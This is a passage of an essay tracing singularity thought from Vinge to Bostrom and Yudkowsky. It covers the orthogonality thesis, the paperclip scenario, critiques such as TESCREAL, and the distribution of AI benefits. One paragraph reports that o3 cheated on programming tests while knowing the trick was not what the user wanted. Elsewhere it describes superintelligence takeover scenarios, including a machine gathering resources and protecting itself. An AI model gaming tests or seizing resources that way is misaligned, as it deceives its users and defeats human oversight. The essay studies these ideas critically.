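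In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made the barrier between human and superhuman minds geographical, with thought working differently in different parts of the galaxy. Near the centre, no intelligence is possible. Farther out, in the Slow Zone, which contains Earth, minds can reach only about the human level. Faster-than-light travel becomes possible in the Beyond, and superhuman "Powers" can exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Ordinary characters in the Beyond can trade with the Powers or run from them without the reader having to follow a Power's thoughts. Vinge told Hanson that he had built this universe to try out different possibilities.

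The novel also contains the Tines, doglike animals whose packs each form a single mind. When a member dies or a new one joins, the pack's personality changes. Vinge had said that selves that merge and change size would help make the post-human world strange, yet readers have little trouble following the Tines. Hanson cited them as an example of the thoughtful speculation that Vinge's talk of the unknowable discouraged. The Tines are only about as clever as people, however, so they show that readers can understand a strange kind of self but leave open whether anyone could understand a far superior intellect.

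In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky collected 16 devices that could keep humans and superhuman minds in the same story. He called them "Zone Barriers" and rated how likely each was in reality.

| How people and superminds can share a story | Example | Yudkowsky's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Superminds soon leave our universe | *Marooned in Realtime* | Moderate probability |
| By a general agreement, superminds leave some computing power to the race that made them | Greg Egan's *Permutation City* | Low probability |
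| Older minds prefer to live near strong gravity | Brin's *Heaven's Reach* | Slightly plausible |
| Progress stalls a little above the human level | John Barnes's *Mother of Storms* | Slightly plausible |
| Everyone improves at the same pace | Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction* | Very slightly plausible |
| High intelligence works only in some regions | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Not plausible |

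He gave no calculations for these ratings. The list is more useful as a guide to what a story has to assume, since a writer who wants recognisable people after the singularity needs a reason for the superminds to leave them alone.

Broderick remarked in 2012 that the difficulty of knowing what comes after the singularity had rarely silenced science fiction writers, because they could at least describe the changes leading up to it.

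Egan, an Australian novelist with a degree in mathematics, went further than most. *Permutation City* (1994) follows people who live as software and can edit their own minds, and tells much of the story from their point of view. He has since argued, much as Sullivan did, that any species capable of abstract reasoning stands on an equal footing with every other. Vinge did not go that far, but he told Sullivan that Egan's stories about quantum mechanics had made him stop and think. They suggested kinds of progress that his usual measures did not cover at all, and he began to suspect that his own optimism was "homey and conservative".

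## Would it be good, and for whom?

Vinge's 1993 paper was darker than most of what the other writers published, though he may have come to think of his optimism as homey. In the paper, he asked how bad the world after the singularity could be and answered, "pretty bad". Minsky was sure the change was desirable and wrote only a line about the dangers.

### Vinge's worst case and his best

The obvious danger was extinction. Drexler had suggested that governments with mature nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge thought another outcome might be more frightening, and compared it to the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of human ability, either to run machines or as parts of larger minds. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people today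 would put them in a mental hospital. None would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to human beings that remained.

Whether this is worse than extinction depends on what such a mind feels. A mind that feels nothing cannot be badly off. But if such minds can suffer, the number suffering could far exceed the number of people who have ever lived, because software is easy to copy.

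Vinge saw no reliable protection against dangerous machines. He thought any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals. Intelligence amplification also worried him, because it could create "a rather sinister elite". He suggested that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

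In the best future he could imagine, people would become their own successors and remember where they came from. They would be kind to anyone who chose not to change, and might even let those people think they were the masters of godlike slaves. People could live for as long as the universe lasted. But he thought even this future would undermine the ordinary idea of a self:

1. A mind whose capacity never grows cannot live for ever. After a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person.
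2. To live indefinitely, a mind must therefore keep growing.
3. Once it has grown enough, it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be.
4. So even an immortal gradually gives way to something new.

Vinge's figure of a few thousand years was a guess. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person who learns for 12 hours a day gains about 32 million bits a year. A brain that could use all of its roughly 50 terabytes for such memories would take more than ten million years to fill. Even a full mind could avoid repeating itself by forgetting its early centuries. But it would then lose touch with its first self through forgetting instead of growth, so Vinge's conclusion still holds.

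It is less clear that the conclusion should trouble anyone. Most adults remember almost nothing of being three and have little in common with the child they were, yet few think of growing up as a kind of death. Vinge's other worry is harder to answer with this comparison. He expected people to copy and merge parts of themselves, and a merged mind has no single childhood to look back on. He concluded that the new era would not fit ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

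This is probably true of some moral ideas. For example, a court could hardly punish a thief who had since merged with the victim. But pain would still be bad in a mind with no fixed boundaries, so Vinge's argument undermines ideas about guilt, promises and property more than it does the idea that suffering matters.

### Broderick on wanting to live

In the 1998 exchange over Vinge's singularity, Broderick said he was amazed at how many people denounced the idea of living indefinitely. They told him life would lose its sweetness without the pain of losing it. He granted that hunger makes food taste better, but asked whether freedom requires a class of slaves, or whether people can enjoy their health only because somebody else may die of cancer. He compared people who defended death to prisoners who see no chance of escape and console themselves that captivity is good for them.

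Broderick did not expect everyone to use the extra time well. Some would waste it, and others would find endless choice so terrifying that they killed themselves, a decision he thought the rest would have to respect. But he pointed out that little of a hundred-year life is free, because people spend about a quarter of it learning the basics and may lose another quarter or more to failing health. Someone who takes up the violin in middle age looks faintly comic to their friends, but he thought this would change if people's abilities did not decline. He also expected many ordinary people to follow science for pleasure.

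The comparison with prisoners is a good reason to be suspicious when people praise something they cannot avoid. It does not show that they are wrong, because it assumes that death is like a prison, which they dispute. It also does not answer other objections, such as the fear that dictators would live forever, which even someone who wants to live forever could share.

Vinge agreed with Broderick but added a warning. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand. To live for a million or a billion, he thought, he would have to become something much greater than himself. He did not object to this, but he said the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed".

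### From park benches to paperclips

Vinge doubted that people could build lasting safeguards into a superhuman mind, but in 1998 Bostrom was more confident. He argued that a machine's values would set the course of the future, which assumed that a superintelligence would keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. He thought it was wrong to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose a worthier goal. In his view, a superintelligence could want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

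Four years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) included this mistake in a discussion of disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Among the ways such life might end suddenly, he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in rough order of probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody turns off. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. This could happen without anyone wanting it, if the programmers treated a means as an end. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but that figure covered every cause and had no time limit.

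In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. His remedy was to make friendliness the machine's top goal. A truly friendly machine would not choose to stop being friendly, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. But a machine whose top goal was making paperclips would keep that goal for the same reason, so a mistake in choosing the original goal could be impossible to correct.

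Bostrom still wanted people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that humanity would probably face the risk from superintelligence sooner or later, and that a friendly one could remove the risk from nanotechnology. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk of disaster and nanotechnology a 20 percent risk. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only the 30 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both, for a total of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent. But if people use the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 10 percent, the total falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, and waiting is slightly safer. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much people would learn during a delay, which he did not estimate.

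Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger famous. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had cofounded, describes three of the "malignant" failures in the book. In perverse instantiation, the machine follows its makers' instructions literally, for example by paralysing people's faces to make them smile. In infrastructure profusion, it turns everything in reach into equipment for a harmless-sounding task. In mind crime, it creates conscious minds inside itself and mistreats them, which is close to what Vinge had feared in 1993.

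The sociologist Steve Fuller, also writing for the IEET, found this attitude to risk "rather un-transhumanist". He thought that Bostrom should consider what radical change might make possible, and that a disaster was much more likely to kill part of humanity than all of it. Fuller's boldness makes sense for disasters that survivors can recover and learn from, but Bostrom was writing about disasters that would leave no survivors.

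In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposed that everything had gone well and asked what people would do when machines could do every useful task better. Broderick had thought only a slave would ask what to do with so much freedom. Bostrom thought even leisure would lose some of its purpose, since nobody would need to exercise if a drug had the same effect. He suggested that pleasure, rich experience, games and ties to other people could still make life worth living.

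Bostrom's emphasis changed more than his beliefs did. In 2002 he noted that if what matters most is that people now alive become posthuman, an 80-year delay might itself count as an existential disaster. In 2003 he already expected a superintelligence to be able to end disease and poverty.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who was 18 at the time of the 1998 exchange, had no wish to put human values into a machine. He warned his readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, and that if he had to choose between the new minds and humanity, he would side with the new minds. His argument was short:

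1. Moral questions have true answers.
2. Much smarter minds would be better at finding those answers, and more likely to act on them.
3. The best thing people can do is therefore to create smarter minds.
4. If those minds exterminate people, they will have reasons so good that the victims would agree if they were clever enough to understand.

He also advised programmers never to impose goals on an AI. An order to serve humans could go wrong if the machine changed its idea of "serve" or "humans". He wanted the AI to pursue only goals it could support with logic, and expected it to become inert if its reasoning went wrong.

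Yudkowsky admitted that the first step might be false, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality depends on the observer. But the second step can fail even if the first is true, because knowing what is right is different from caring about it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Such a skill can serve opposite ends. If a programmer reverses the scores a chess program gives to positions, the same search will find the worst moves instead of the best.

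Bostrom borrowed another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man caring about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be brilliant at planning, including at moving all his suffering to a Tuesday. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a powerful planner might be unable to grasp them.

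If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence need not be good, but it doesn't follow that one would probably be bad. AI companies train language models on human writing, and the results are nothing like minds picked at random. But there is evidence that a model can know what a user wants without caring about it. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on programming tests. When the researchers asked o3 ten times whether one such trick was what the user had wanted, it answered no every time.

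Yudkowsky eventually rejected his own argument. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he asked where a superintelligence would get a procedure for discovering morality if nobody could write one into the AI that started the process. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he called his old view of morality mysterious, meaning that it explained nothing.

The change was gradual. By 2001 he thought programmers should make an AI friendly, but mainly as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traced the final break to a science fiction story he never finished. Its plot involved a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen without thinking about them. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection both steer events towards particular results. With this third example, he saw that such a process could steer the future anywhere without wisdom.

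He then saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, filling the universe with generic tools such as computers with no programs to run. Bostrom's 2012 paper explains why. Energy, computers and survival help with almost any goal, so a machine still looking for the right goal would gather resources and protect itself in the meantime.

A reader called Roko objected that not every mind works by steering towards a fixed set of preferences, since a growing mind may change the terms in which it describes the world. Yudkowsky agreed that people do not work that way but stood by his insight. The objection weakens predictions about how a particular machine will behave, but it does not restore the 1998 argument, which needed every sufficiently clever mind to end up good. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title very different from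 the position he held at 18.

### The motives of believers

Yudkowsky's youthful loyalty to the Singularity sounded religious, and several participants in the 1998 exchange had noticed a religious quality in the idea. Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians had expected to reach it through theories of society and the mind, and others had put their faith in eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies or encryption. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society, which can be unkind to clever people. Yet Brin also thought a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction would spread faster than wisdom, which is a reason to hope for a singularity but not to expect one.

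Vinge replied that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and that thinkers who deny having a bias deceive themselves. In an afterword to *Marooned in Realtime*, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with evidence for the singularity. Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes. He concluded that anything so attractive needed careful checking, and went on to check Vinge's assumptions about speed.

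Jaron Lanier, who later published Minsky's dinner-table story, was less gentle in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*, where he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". In the version on Edge, the first belief is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality. He thought five such beliefs led to an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world. In the closing passage, he compared it to Marxism because both treat history as predestined.

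Some of Lanier's targets thought he was attacking their characters. In *Cybernetic Totalism?*, posted to the Extropians' list, Alambar (2000) called his essay more of a "hit piece" than a considered argument. In an editor's note to the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, the editor summarized it as a claim that Lanier was virtuous and everyone else was evil and deluded, but admitted that this summary was uncharitable.

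Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec and Kurzweil shared a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Both groups felt trapped in a flawed world, expected a perfect one to replace it, and hoped to enter it in new and better bodies. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious in any way. Yudkowsky said no, and that humanity should admit religion was a mistake and move on. He can be sincere about this and still fit Geraci's pattern, which concerns what people hope for rather than whether they believe in God.

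The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most serious charge in 2024, in the journal First Monday. They argued that seven related movements descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century, and that the movements' dream of utopia drives the race to build human-level AI. They grouped the movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes to spread minds through space), rationalism (which trains people to reason better), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited money) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future).

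Evidence supports parts of this. Julian Huxley, who helped to popularise the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". He added that test scores were rising and that evolution was far too slow for this to matter. In January 2023 he apologised for and repudiated a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s.

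Some of those accused had already answered earlier versions of the charge. In 2003 the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom edited, condemned the coercion of the old eugenics and its assumptions about race and class. In 2023 Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory and complained that it lumped together people with opposite politics and ignored transhumanism's left-wing past.

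The movements have personal links, as the Extropians' list shows, and share the aim of improving human abilities. They differ over coercion, though many free choices about which children to have could add up to a result that nobody voted for. This history is a good reason to examine any proposal for improving people, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine can design a better machine.

A forecaster's motives affect how much weight to give their confidence, because if someone would predict a singularity whatever the evidence, other people learn nothing from the prediction. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, describes how Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's belongings so that an AI can one day recreate him. Readers may reasonably wonder whether grief has influenced Kurzweil's dates. But Becker's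 criticism of Kurzweil's best-known graph is more damaging, and it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's motives. The graph shows the gaps between great events shrinking towards the present, and Becker points out that it is a countdown to the present drawn on a logarithmic scale. If someone picks events from a billion years ago, 100 million, ten million and so on, the gaps shrink tenfold each time, and they always seem to vanish at the date when the person draws the graph.

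### Objections that don't depend on motives

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, largely accepted the forecasts but objected to the future they described. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that his unease began with a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. He feared robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves, so one accident or one small group could do enormous damage. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

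Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that such technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Both views have some historical support. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, as Joy noted, so governments can abandon a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons and secretly kept making them.

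Besides insults, Lanier (2000) offered arguments in *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, including that hardware was improving much faster than software, which is close to Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint. This objection was strong in 2000 but is weaker now, because programs that learn have turned faster hardware into new abilities. In his reply, published by Edge as *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil conceded at least one of Lanier's six objections, that subjective experience is real and important.

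In the chapter excerpted by Powell's, Lanier later argued that software designers who believe in a coming singularity may stop making tools for people and start preparing for the event. His example was Microsoft Word, which would suddenly treat the user's text as an outline. He thought this created extra work and mainly promoted the idea that computers understand people better than people understand themselves. A much simpler explanation is that the program applied the outline format too readily, and plenty of bad software has no philosophy behind it. Lanier was also wrong that the living could never verify a singularity. That may be true if everyone dies or uploads at once, but Vinge and Bostrom described several versions that would leave witnesses.

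In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue that Bostrom sets the threshold for existential risk needlessly high, so that violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had written that even the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He also wrote that calling a risk endurable did not make it acceptable. The dispute is over how to weigh the suffering of people who exist against the loss of a future that might contain vastly more people, and no forecast about machines can settle it.

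Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their history being right. Engineers normally specify what a system is for and test whether it does that safely. A machine meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres would rather people built systems for particular tasks. Hillis's airline pilots, who have to pass tests for one particular job, are closer to what they want.

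### Who would get the benefits?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least all humans, and probably many other creatures that can feel, should receive a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. If the benefits were vast enough, he saw little point in haggling over exact shares. If the world's output grew a thousandfold and the owners of the machines kept 99 percent, sharing the remaining 1 percent equally would still give everyone ten times today's average income.

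The calculation is reassuring only if the owners give up the 1 percent. Bostrom saw the danger that the makers of a superintelligence would build it to serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it. Even people who received ten times today's income might have no say in how the owners used the machines. In the 1990s Vinge's "sinister elite" was a small group of people with improved brains. By 2026 a few companies owned the most powerful AI systems, and the people who ran those companies had gained this control without improving their brains.
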